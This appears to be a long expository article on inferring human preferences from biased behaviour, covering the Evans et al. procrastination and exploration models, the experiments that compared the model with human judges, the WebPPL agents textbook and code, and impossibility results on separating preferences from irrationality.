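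Then the agent works on the last possible day. The four remaining low-noise agents have rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8, so the average *R* in this simplified count rises from about 3 to 6.25. In the full calculation, the Possibly Discounting model also infers a much higher reward than before and hardly changes its estimate of the noise. Most people would conclude roughly the same about a colleague who hands in a report an hour before it is due.

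The Optimal model has no such explanation. A consistent agent would have done the task on the first day if it cared about it, and never if it did not. The model therefore attributes the choices to extreme noise, and its estimate of the reward jumps. The textbook says the new estimate exceeds the cost of work by a big margin. Steinhardt and Evans, discussing a nearly identical case in an AI Alignment Forum post, say the estimate shoots back to where it was before the first day. The two descriptions are compatible because the textbook's starting values for *R* average 4.4, well above the cost of 1. Choices that are almost random contain almost no information about the reward, so the model returns to its initial assumptions.

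In Steinhardt and Evans's version, the Optimal model already assigns a very high probability after six days that the agent, Alice, does not care about the task. An assistant using this model might take the task off her list. If it kept the task and saw her finish, it would then treat her daily choices as almost random. It would have no reason to expect her to leave the next paper until the last day as well, or to offer help with starting earlier.

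In a variant from the talk slides, the work never gets done. The agent can promise a friend comments on a paper, which commits it to a day of tedious work, or it can do nothing. It makes the promise straight away and then puts off the work for the remaining seven days, losing a little utility each day the promise is unfulfilled. According to Evans and colleagues, both models infer that the agent places a low value on helping the friend, but the model that allows discounting gives a higher estimate, because steep discounting could explain the delay. The Optimal model also has to infer high noise, since a consistent agent would not accept even a small loss for a promise it did not intend to keep.

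### Chocolate or champagne

The textbook's other case is about curiosity. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other either always gives champagne, which is worth 20 to the agent, or always gives nothing. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is the champagne option. The observer knows all this but not how much the agent likes chocolate. The agent takes the chocolate and doesn't try the other option.

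How much this reveals depends on the number of choices ahead. Let *n* be that number and *c* the value of chocolate. An agent that sticks with chocolate gets *cn* in total. If it tries the unknown arm first, it has a 0.3 chance of champagne every time, worth 20*n*. It has a 0.7 chance of getting nothing once and then returning to chocolate for the other *n* − 1 choices. The attempt is therefore worth

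0.3 · 20*n* + 0.7 · *c*(*n* − 1)

An optimal agent will skip the unknown arm only if *cn* is greater than this, which simplifies to

*c* > 6*n*/(0.3*n* + 0.7)

The threshold is 9.2 for two choices and 16.2 for ten, and it approaches 20 as the number of choices grows. With many choices ahead, a single wasted turn is a small loss compared with the chance of champagne every time afterwards. An optimal agent that turns down the chance with ten choices left must like chocolate nearly as much as champagne. It will keep turning it down, because the threshold falls as the choices run out.

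A Reward-myopic agent looks only one step ahead, so it compares *c* with 0.3 × 20, or 6, however many choices remain. If chocolate is worth 8 to the agent, it will never try the other arm, even though champagne would be worth 20. An observer who assumed the agent was optimal and saw it pass up ten chances to try that arm would conclude that chocolate was worth more than 16.

The textbook gives the observer a prior on chocolate with an average of about 10. It compares an Optimal model with one that also allows agents with short look-aheads. In the second model, the most likely look-ahead is one step and the longest is ten. The estimates below apply the threshold to those priors and ignore noise.

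| Choices ahead | Optimal agent skips the unknown arm if chocolate is worth more than | Average estimate for chocolate, assuming optimality | Average estimate, allowing short look-aheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 15.0 |

With two choices ahead, assuming optimal planning makes little difference. With ten, the Optimal model rates chocolate almost as highly as champagne. The other model's estimate hardly changes, but it assigns more probability to a short look-ahead. Someone who has ordered the same dish at a restaurant for years may love it, or may never have thought past the next meal. The longer that person could have benefited from trying something else, the more these explanations differ.

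This comparison depends on the observer knowing that the agent assigns champagne a probability of 0.3. An agent who thinks the other arm is probably worthless has little reason to try it, even if it plans ahead. If the agent's probability were 0.1, the threshold for ten choices would be 10.5 instead of 16.2. A pessimistic planner and a short-sighted one can therefore make the same choices, and an observer who also had to infer the agent's belief would learn even less about how much it likes chocolate.

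A similar problem arises with rare dangers. In the slides' example, a hiker called John chooses a spectacular tall peak over a safer short one, knowing that the tall peak carries a small risk of death or injury. An observer who assumes that John weighs the risk correctly must infer a higher value for the view when the risk is higher. Evans and colleagues compare this with a model of John as a Monte Carlo planner, which easily misses rare outcomes. Under that model, John might choose the tall peak for a view that he would not knowingly risk his life for.

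### How far simulated evidence goes

The cases show that assuming optimality can lead to confident but mistaken conclusions, even when the choices are very simple. One example is enough to establish this, and the calculations are easy to check. The same thing happens with other models of temptation. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models decisions as produced by a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, without hyperbolic discounting. Standard IRL can infer the wrong goals for these agents too, and can recommend interventions that leave them worse off. An adapted algorithm infers the goals correctly.

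These examples don't show how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers picked the episodes to illustrate the problem and the actions came with no true utilities against which to score the answers. In the procrastination case, the Optimal model looks wrong because the agent finishes the work. If the agent had really not cared, the model's forecast of 0.005 would have been better than 0.2. A fair comparison requires knowing what share of people who still haven't started on the second-to-last day go on to finish, and a simulation cannot provide that number.

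The results also depend on the values that the modellers chose. With a waiting cost of 0.1 a day, a low-noise Naive agent needs a *k* greater than 1 to put the work off until the last chance and then do it. Such an agent would rather have $50 today than $100 tomorrow. If the textbook had stopped at *k* = 1, its Possibly Discounting model would have contained no low-noise agent that behaved as observed, and only noise could have explained the behaviour, as in the Optimal model. With a waiting cost of 0.01, however, a *k* of just over 0.15 could be enough. Milder discounting can therefore easily produce the same procrastination, but the particular probabilities mean little outside the textbook's settings.

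A good fit to an invented episode also can't show that real people discount hyperbolically. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) studies agents who are perfectly patient but can only estimate future benefits by noisy mental simulation. They sensibly give noisier estimates less weight and rely more on their prior expectations. If those expectations are centred on zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay *d*, the weight on the estimate is exactly 1/(1 + *kd*). The agents then behave as if they discounted a distant café, although they care about the future as much as the present. A person like this might want better information about the café, and would have less use for a device that kept them away from donuts.

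People also make mistakes that none of these models include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and misses it anyway because they underestimated how long the paper would take. Psychologists call this common error the planning fallacy. In the textbook's procrastination case the task always takes exactly one day, so the agent cannot make this mistake. An observer applying the Possibly Discounting model to the student could attribute the late nights to discounting, noise or a change in the value of the paper, but not to the planning fallacy.

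## Experiments comparing the model with human judges

The simulated episodes had no true utilities against which Evans and colleagues could check the model's answers. Nobody can observe someone else's preferences directly, and the agent's choices couldn't serve as a check because the question was how to interpret them. The researchers therefore compared the model with human judges, assuming that people are expert at inferring each other's preferences in simple everyday situations. According to Kumar, they treated human inferences as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still so primitive. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with help from Daniel Hawthorne, a psychologist at Stanford.

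Research on children supports part of this assumption. As *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* recounts, children recognise by about 18 months that other people can have different preferences from their own. Preschoolers can infer that someone likes an item if the person picks it more often than chance would predict. But these findings concern people who choose what they like, and it is harder to judge the preferences of someone who is ignorant or tempted.

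### Experiment 1: rating explanations

In the first experiment, 120 participants in two groups judged an agent who knew the area. Both groups first saw two episodes that suggested the agent liked the café best. One group then saw the agent set out towards the café but end up at the donut shop, while the other saw the agent take the long way round to the café. Participants then rated four explanations of the new walk on a scale from 1 to 3.

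Both groups rated temptation highest as an explanation. Participants thought the first agent had given in to it and the second had avoided it. They gave lower ratings to the possibilities that the agent wanted a change or simply liked donuts or long walks.

People may rate an explanation highly once they read it, even if they would never have thought of it. A pilot study partly answers this worry. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks in their own words and took the four explanations from the most frequent answers. The earlier episodes are a bigger limitation because they had already given participants good evidence that the agent preferred the café. Participants only had to explain why someone with that preference might end up with a donut, whereas a preference-learning algorithm usually has to work out the preference as well.

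### Experiment 2: explanations in people's own words

In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes, did not know whether the agent knew the area, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the walk that ended at the donut shop, and the two branches of the donut chain could now differ in quality. Forty people explained the detour, in which the noodle shop was closed.

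Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories and matched each to a property of the model's agent:

| Explanation | Property in the model |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't know that the nearer donut shop was open | Belief that it was open below 0.15 |
| The agent wrongly thought the noodle shop was open | Belief that it was open above 0.85 |
| The agent preferred the farther donut shop to the nearer one | Higher utility for the farther shop |
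| The agent gave in to temptation or planned around it | Naive or Sophisticated type |

Few answers fell outside these categories. Evans and colleagues scored the same explanations with the model by calculating the probability of the observed walk given each property. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both people's answers and the model's scores. Time inconsistency scores lower in the model because a Naive or Sophisticated agent takes these walks only if its utilities fall within a narrow range.

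On each walk, the three highest-scoring properties were the same for the participants and the model. There were only four properties, so this means the same one came last in both rankings, which would happen a quarter of the time if the rankings were random. The scores also measure different things, because the model's scores leave out how common each property is, whereas a participant might mention an overlooked shop simply because people often overlook shops.

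Evans and colleagues conclude that people explain such behaviour by systematic factors rather than unexplainable error. The task encouraged this, since people asked to explain a walk will look for a reason. Still, many participants thought of false beliefs unprompted, which is good evidence that a model of human judgment should include them. The evidence for temptation is weaker. Temptation ranked first when participants already knew the agent's tastes and had a list of explanations to rate, but it ranked below the other explanations when they had neither that knowledge nor a list. Several things changed between the experiments, so it is impossible to tell which of them caused the drop.

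### Experiment 3: fifty answers about two donuts and one salad

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the two donut visits and the single detour to the café, and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent ("+/- 7 for 95% CI") chose the café, and compare this with the model's probability of 0.59.

The printed margin looks too small. If each participant gave one answer, 54 per cent is 27 people out of 50, and the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side, so it should run from about 40 to 68 per cent. The printed margin is probably a single standard error. It would be correct as a 95 per cent margin if there had been about 195 independent answers.

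The experiment doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54 per cent) did so, but random guessing would produce at least that many café answers about one time in three. Excluding an even split with the same percentage would have taken about 600 participants. The result does count against the idea that people always take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, because nearly all participants following that rule would have answered "donuts". But some participants may have been guessing, which would also produce a roughly even split.

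Even if the 54 per cent were precise, it would measure the share of participants who named the café, whereas the model's 0.59 is the probability that the café was the favourite. If every participant had agreed with that probability and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have named the café, just as they would have if they were 99 per cent sure. The near-even split shows that participants disagreed or guessed, but it is little evidence of how confident any of them was. Asking each participant for a probability would have made the numbers comparable.

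Participants could also have chosen the café without thinking about temptation. In the food scenarios of *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people inferred a stronger desire for a food when someone made more effort to eat it. Walking a long way to a café when donuts are closer looks like the same kind of effort. Evans and colleagues argue that participants saw the detour as planning around temptation, because people in the first two experiments had explained it that way. But that was not one of the leading explanations in Experiment 2. It could have helped to include a control group who saw the agent walk equally far to the café with no donut shop to avoid.

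### How well people read ordinary choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested the basic approach on many more choices, none involving false beliefs or temptation. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices by hypothetical people. Half saw choices between bags of candy, and the rest between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X, or a tolerance for shock X. For example, taking X alone over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence of a liking for X, while taking X with three other candies over a bag with one is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do that.

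The model added up the values of the items in each option and applied the softmax rule. Its ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candies and 0.90 for shocks, although Jern and colleagues had not fitted it to the students' answers. They compared it with a regression on up to ten surface features, such as the number of items in the chosen bag. The regression's correlation averaged only 0.77 on candy choices held back from its training. The result for shocks was less clear, because a single feature matched 21 of the 39 remaining students better than the model did.

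In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare pairs of choices. When someone picked the same bag again, participants took it as stronger evidence of a preference. The repetition would add no information if people always picked their favourite, so participants evidently expected some noise in the choices. These experiments support the softmax rule as a description of how people interpret ordinary choices, but they cannot show that the interpretations are correct, because the choosers were hypothetical and had no real preferences.

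*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) compared observers' estimates with the measured preferences of real people. Sixteen people repeatedly chose how to divide points between themselves and someone else. Another 46 people watched 12 decisions by each of them and estimated how generous each one was. The final estimates correlated with the measured preferences at 0.84 when observers saw the choices, and at 0.41 when they saw only how long each decision took. Observers also tended to assume that others were like themselves, especially when they had little information.

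Bavard and colleagues measured generosity from the choosers' own decisions, so an observer could do well just by summarising those decisions accurately. If some choosers regretted their choices, as the smoker does, this comparison would not reveal it.

Using artificial agents avoids this problem because researchers can decide in advance what the agents want. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked people to predict the choices of such agents in a similar game. A Bayesian model that treats motives as matters of degree fit people's predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sort people into types. When participants played each other, however, they at first wrongly expected strangers to be bothered more by having less than others than by having more. The choosers on the whole showed the opposite pattern. An algorithm trained to agree with these participants'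 judgments would learn the same mistaken expectation.

### Whether judges allow for other people's errors

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) ran the closest parallel to Experiment 3 in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They showed 100 participants simulated people walking through three mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers did not know they could cut through certain blocks. One of these walkers preferred pink but could reach it without a shortcut in only one maze, so they went to yellow in the other two.

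Seventy per cent of participants (95 per cent interval about 61 to 79 per cent) correctly inferred that this walker preferred pink. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 per cent were right. A standard IRL model, which assumed that everyone knew about the shortcuts, gave the wrong answer with high confidence in the hard case. However, participants had read in the instructions that people might overlook the shortcuts, so they did not have to think of this error themselves.

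For time inconsistency, the best evidence comes from economics. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 accounting students who had to email their instructor a choice of company for a project. On average, they predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. The later published version describes an online experiment with a laborious task. It estimates β, the factor in quasi-hyperbolic discounting that equals 1 for someone with no bias towards the present. Participants' actual behaviour implied a β of 0.82, while their predictions implied 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves.

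People can therefore allow well for procrastination in others, which supports using outside judges, but they allow for almost none of their own. This complicates the project's original plan to compare its algorithms with people's judgments about their own preferences. Someone who misjudges their self-control can still know what they want, but a person who expects no lapses may also explain them badly afterwards.

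Judges do worse when nobody has told them what error to look for. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,550 participants. In the first, observers watched earlier players choose partners from two groups in a money-sharing game. The earlier players had read stereotypes that favoured one group, although both groups shared equally often. Observers did not notice the favouritism. They estimated that members of the favoured group shared about 3.5 percentage points more often, and then favoured that group themselves. In the third experiment, where the earlier players were more biased, the imagined gap was 6.6 points.

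The observers had to find generous partners, not work out what the earlier players wanted, so this is only indirect evidence about preference inference. But it closely resembles the false-belief cases, because the players acted on a mistaken belief and the observers took their choices as a sign that the chosen partners were better.

Judges can also overreact to a single surprising act. In *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape*, Son and Yoo (2026) had people chase a moving target alongside a computer-controlled opponent. Participants overestimated how competitive the opponent was after it acted more competitively than they expected, but made no similar error when it was unexpectedly cooperative.

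### Agreement without accuracy

If people share a mistaken view of each other, a model can match their judgments almost perfectly and still be wrong about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found this pattern in language models tested in 2024. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 47 candy choices from the study by Jern and colleagues and asked it to reason step by step. Its ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. When they asked it to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems about gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual choices. The correlation with a rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff was 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions and 0.48 for people's actual choices.

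Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share a human tendency to think others are more rational than they really are. They did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so they rely on earlier research for the human side of the comparison. A 2006 study found that people underestimate how much risk influences others, whether those others seek it or avoid it.

Agreement with human judges is still a common test. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between its model's judgments and those of people who watched an agent handle building blocks and judged what it was trying to build. This is a sensible test for a theory of how people understand each other, but an assistant that acts for the regretful smoker needs to be right about the smoker's values, and the judges might agree on the wrong answer.

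Evans and colleagues recognised this limitation and named more realistic settings and a standard other than human inferences as priorities for further work. One alternative is to compare the model's inferences with the known preferences of simulated agents, but these agents make only the mistakes that researchers programmed. Real people make other mistakes too, but researchers have to work out their preferences from their choices or from what they say about themselves.

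## The online textbook and its software

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the project's online textbook, teaches readers to program simulated agents that make different kinds of mistakes. Readers can edit and run the code in the browser. Evans started the book in spring 2016 and led the writing. According to Kumar, Filan contributed substantially while working as a research assistant, and Salvatier, a professional software engineer, worked on the accompanying code library, especially its graphics. The Future of Life Institute and the investor Alexander Tamas funded the book, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's release announcement.

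Kumar gives two reasons for writing the book. The team's conference papers assumed a background in machine learning, and it wanted to explain inverse reinforcement learning to anyone who knew some mathematics and programming. The papers were also too short to describe the method or the software properly, so the book was meant to give AI researchers the details, with working examples.

The early chapters build agents that plan well, starting with single choices and moving on to MDPs, POMDPs and reinforcement learning, in which the agent must also learn how its world works. The fourth chapter uses these agents to infer preferences from behaviour. The fifth explains why good planners can be poor models of people, adds hyperbolic discounting and myopia, and ends with joint inference, including examples of a procrastinator and a chocolate lover. Later chapters cover how to use the library and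 how several agents reason about each other. A sixth chapter on algorithms was never finished, and at least two of its pages are still stubs.

An early lesson distinguishes randomness in the environment from randomness in the agent's choices, which an observer could easily confuse. Alice is hiking above a steep hill, where a fall would lower her utility by 10. On dry ground she takes the short route along the edge. If mud makes her slip sideways on one step in ten, she takes the long way round. Noise in her choices affects her plans much less, because a softmax agent rarely makes an error as bad as walking off the edge. The textbook compares such an agent to someone who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but concentrates when more is.

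### Planning as inference

A probabilistic program makes random choices. Running it forwards simulates what might happen, and conditioning it on data shows which random choices could have produced the data. The book uses WebPPL, a small language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller built from part of JavaScript. Their tutorial *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* explains that WebPPL has no loops, so a function repeats a step by calling itself. This recursion suits an agent that plans by simulating its own next choice.

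The simplest way to use data in WebPPL is the `condition` statement, which rules out every program run that fails a test. Suppose a program flips three coins and conditions on exactly two landing heads. Three of the eight equally likely results pass the test, and the first coin is heads in two of those three, so its probability of being heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Planning as inference applies the same idea to actions. The program assumes that a goal was reached and infers which action led to it. For example, Tom wants pizza and can go to an Italian or a French restaurant, but only the Italian one serves it. The program picks a restaurant at random and conditions on Tom eating pizza. In every run that meets that condition, Tom goes to the Italian restaurant.

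This works less well when outcomes are uncertain. In the book's next example, Tom cares only about the quality of his meal, and each restaurant has good and bad nights.

| Meal | Utility | Probability at the Italian restaurant | Probability at the French restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Good | 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Spectacular | 8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A program that conditioned on a spectacular meal would choose the Italian restaurant for Tom with probability 0.8, because spectacular meals are four times as common there as at the French one. But bad meals are also four times as common there, and the Italian restaurant has a lower expected utility, 3.2 compared with 5.3.

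The book therefore replaces `condition` with `factor`, which makes some runs more likely than others without ruling any out. `factor(x)` multiplies a run's weight by *e* to the power *x*. If a program flips three coins and passes the number of heads to `factor`, three heads become about twenty times as likely as three tails.

For Tom, the program picks a restaurant at random and weights it by *e* raised to the power of α times its expected utility. With α = 1, the Italian restaurant gets a weight of *e*^3.2, or about 24.5, and the French one gets *e*^5.3, or about 200. Tom therefore goes to the French restaurant with probability 200/224.5, or about 0.89.

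This is the softmax rule again. It comes from the choice of factor, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it. The textbook defends softmax as a simple model of imperfect choice that researchers have tested on people. It also notes that choice probabilities change smoothly with utilities, which allows some useful techniques for inferring one from the other.

### A discounter in two functions

Evans and colleagues print a short program for an agent with hyperbolic discounting. It has two functions, `agent`, which chooses an action, and `expUtility`, which values one. In outline:

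```
agent(state, delay):
    draw an action at random
    factor(α × expUtility(state, action, delay))
    return the action

expUtility(state, action, delay):
    if the state is final, return 0
    now = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    simulate the next state
    next action = a draw from agent(next state, delay + 1)
    later = average of expUtility(next state, next action, delay + 1)
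    return now + later
```

The two functions call each other, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. The calls continue until the program reaches a final state, then it adds up the values as the calls return. Wrapping each function in WebPPL's `dp.cache` command makes the program use dynamic programming, so it does not repeat calculations.

As written, the program describes a Naive agent. In the earlier donut example, the agent at the fork calls `agent(door, 3)` to predict what it will do at the door, three steps away, and wrongly expects to walk on to the café.

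To make the agent Sophisticated, the programmer changes `delay + 1` to `0` in the call to `agent`. The agent then makes its prediction with `agent(door, 0)` and correctly expects to buy the donut.

The `delay + 1` in the call to `expUtility` has to stay. If the programmer changed that to 0 as well, the delay would never increase and the agent would not discount at all.

Evans and colleagues argue that writing agents as programs makes it easy to add arbitrary biases, and this example supports them. But a bias can be easy to add even if people don't have it. A programmer could just as easily write an agent that cares only about next year.

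### From planner to preference learner

The program so far computes choices from preferences. To infer preferences from choices, the programmer puts it inside a second inference. The outer program draws a possible set of preferences from a prior and builds an agent that has them. Then an `observe` statement weights that agent by the probability that it would have made the choice the observer saw. The weighted collection of agents is the posterior.

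Suppose an observer knows everything about Tom except whether he values a spectacular meal at 8 or at 30, and thinks the two equally likely. If the value is 8, Tom would choose the Italian restaurant with probability 0.11. If it is 30, the Italian restaurant would be worth 7.6 and the French one 6.4, so the probability would be 0.77. If Tom goes to the Italian restaurant, the probability that he values a spectacular meal at 30 rises to 0.77/(0.77 + 0.11), or about 88 per cent.

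The inner inference represents Tom's planning and the outer one represents the observer's reasoning about Tom. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a similar online textbook by Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum, uses this arrangement to show that the options a person turned down can help reveal what they want. In its example, Sally is at a vending machine where button A gives a bagel nine times out of ten and otherwise a cookie, while button B is broken and gives either with equal probability. When she presses B, the model gives a 70 per cent probability that she wants a cookie, because she would probably have pressed A for a bagel. If both buttons gave cookies nine times out of ten, her choice would not indicate which she wanted.

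The outer program also draws a discount constant and a type for each agent, so that it can infer biases as well as preferences. In the code for the procrastination case, the Optimal and Possibly Discounting models differ only in the line that sets *k*. The same code that estimates preferences also runs each inferred agent forwards to predict whether it will do the work at the last minute.

Programmers can nest inferences further when agents reason about each other. In one of the book's examples, Alice and Bob have lost their phones and are trying to meet at one of two bars. Each would choose the more popular bar 55 per cent of the time without considering the other. When Alice conditions on ending up in the same place as Bob, her probability of choosing the more popular bar rises to 60 per cent. If she also takes into account that Bob is reasoning about her, and so on to a depth of ten, it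 rises to 98 per cent.

The same method can explain why people often hear "some" as "not all". Suppose a listener who thinks every number is equally likely hears that some of three seeds sprouted. Taken literally, this leaves a one-in-three chance that all three did. In the book's model, the listener also considers that a speaker who knew all three had sprouted would probably have said "all", and the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

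### Evidence of use

There is more evidence that people knew about the book than that they learned from it. Kumar reported that Stuhlmüller would use it to teach DARPA's summer school in probabilistic programming in August 2016. The report came out at the end of September but still described the class as upcoming, so it is evidence only that the class was planned.

Kumar also mentions anecdotal evidence that introductory material draws people into AI safety, but it concerns two works other than this textbook. One is a set of blog posts by researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The other is *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, which Kumar credits with attracting people to probabilistic programming and cognitive science. These examples may explain why Evans and the other authors expected their book to help, but they don't show whether it did.

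MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines lists the book as a resource alongside *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*. Steinhardt and Evans recommend it as a tutorial in their Alignment Forum post, though it is Evans's own book. Volunteers at StampyAI included many of its chapters in a dataset of alignment research.

The code provides better evidence of adoption, because someone has to read it to build on it. It is available as a separate library, *webppl-agents*, with ready-made MDP and POMDP agents, street maps and slot-machine problems. According to Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source software, the second edition of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* depends on this library. Goodman worked on both projects, so the dependency is not a sign of wide adoption.

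The developers of a later version, *webppl agents satisfia*, added agents that aim for a satisfactory total reward instead of the highest possible one, with optional penalties for behaving erratically or gaining too much power over future outcomes. This is a different safety problem from learning a smoker's preferences, so the library was useful beyond its original purpose. But this is only one project, and software dependencies and reading lists don't measure how many people finished the book or changed careers because of it.

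### The software in 2026 and its successors

The book's examples depend on WebPPL, whose development has largely stopped. According to GitPedia's *Webppl* page, the latest release, version 0.9.15, came out on 1 April 2019. Developers made smaller changes after that, the last in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which lists 160 open issues.

According to the project's own notes as of June 2026, reproduced on GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* page, WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, and the site runs on a 2019 build that the maintainers have deliberately frozen so that the examples keep working. They also host copies of all outside scripts and fonts on the site, so it does not depend on other companies' servers. Each time someone changes the site, an automatic check rebuilds it and tests its internal links.

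A student can therefore still run the donut example, but a researcher starting a new project would have good reason to choose another language. Rebuilding the frozen software would probably require an old version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

Newer languages can express the same kind of nested inference. Gen, built by researchers at MIT, lets programmers design their own inference algorithms instead of relying on exact enumeration. Others have used it to infer the goals of agents that plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Such an agent can start a plan that is bound to fail, and an observer can still infer its goal. Another MIT language, memo, is designed for models of people reasoning about each other and can run them on graphics processors.

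Hyperbolic discounting has had less attention in these newer languages than in economics. PyLCM, a package for modelling decisions over a lifetime, has a worked example of a Naive saver with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The example uses one rule to calculate what the saver expects to do and another to simulate what the saver does, much as the Naive agent in the textbook predicts its later choices with the wrong delay. It has only three periods, so the program's results can be checked against an exact solution.

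## Proofs and arguments about separating preferences from biases

The Oxford models work from a handful of observed choices, but inferring preferences may remain hard even with unlimited data. In a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, and still very tough for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

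The table of what the person would do doesn't mark which entries are mistakes. An AI system that predicts every entry perfectly can imitate the person but do no better. To do better, it needs a model of the person's errors, so that it can tell which behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Researchers usually choose between models by their accuracy, but accuracy can't decide between two error models that predict the same table and differ in which entries they count as mistakes.

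Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is about right, but not for tasks like designing a city or running a company. Christiano also does not expect that a principled account of what the brain optimises would help, because the answer would most likely be something like reproductive success, and few people want an assistant that pursues that for them.

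### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this problem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, which they revised later that year as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which takes R and returns a behaviour, p(R), that specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer knows the whole behaviour and must infer both R and *p* from it.

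Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the behaviour in question.

Take a smoker with two actions, "smoke" and "abstain", and two situations. In the evening she chooses for the next day, and in the morning she chooses for that day. She always chooses to abstain in the evening and always smokes in the morning. All these pairs fit:

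| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the better action in the evening and the worse one in the morning | Abstaining 1, smoking −1 |
| Takes the worse action in the evening and the better one in the morning | Abstaining −1, smoking 1 |
| Always takes the better action | 1 for abstaining in the evening or smoking in the morning, otherwise 0 |
| Always takes the worse action | −1 for abstaining in the evening or smoking in the morning, otherwise 0 |
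| Abstains in the evening and smokes in the morning, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Most people would pick the top row, in which she wants to quit and gives in to temptation. The second row reverses both her values and her errors. In the third row, she is perfectly rational and likes doing whatever she does. In the fourth she is perfectly anti-rational, and in the last she wants nothing.

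Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, the ones in the top two rows. The smoker could behave in four ways, and a planner assigns one of these to each reward function, so there are 16 planners and 32 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Eight pairs produce her actual behaviour, four with each reward function. An observer who initially treated all 32 pairs as equally likely would therefore still have even odds on whether she wants to smoke after seeing her behaviour.

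Acting on a guess about what she wants could leave her worse off. Suppose an assistant decides each morning whether she smokes, and she gets 1 if it chooses what she wants and −1 if it doesn't. A wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the assistant tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever reward function is hers. No strategy has a better worst case, because any strategy's expected losses under the two reward functions add up to 2. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for longer sequences of choices too, any strategy's worst possible loss is at least half that of the worst strategy available.

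Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL, such as the unknown scale of the utilities, but these are less serious. When several reward functions explain a rational agent's behaviour in one environment, watching the agent in others can narrow them down. But all five explanations of the smoker's behaviour would remain possible after observing any number of new environments, because a planner can specify a different mistake for each environment.

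### Why simplicity does not settle it

The idea that the smoker is always anti-rational looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether favouring simplicity would pick out the reasonable pair. They used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

They first show that no pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. This is because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any program for the pair into a program for the behaviour.

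Some of the absurd pairs almost reach this limit. The pair for the indifferent person in the bottom row combines the shortest program for the behaviour with an instruction to ignore the reward function, and sets every reward to 0. The pair for the perfectly rational person uses the same program to give a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Both need only a few extra lines, so if the behaviour takes a million symbols to write down, these pairs might take a million and fifty.

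The remaining step is to show that the reasonable pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this in the published version but label it a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to record how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such detail. In the third row, for instance, the person never makes a mistake. They add that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, so behaviour alone probably doesn't determine them. They also point out that philosophers and economists have searched without success for a simple way to extract values from behaviour.

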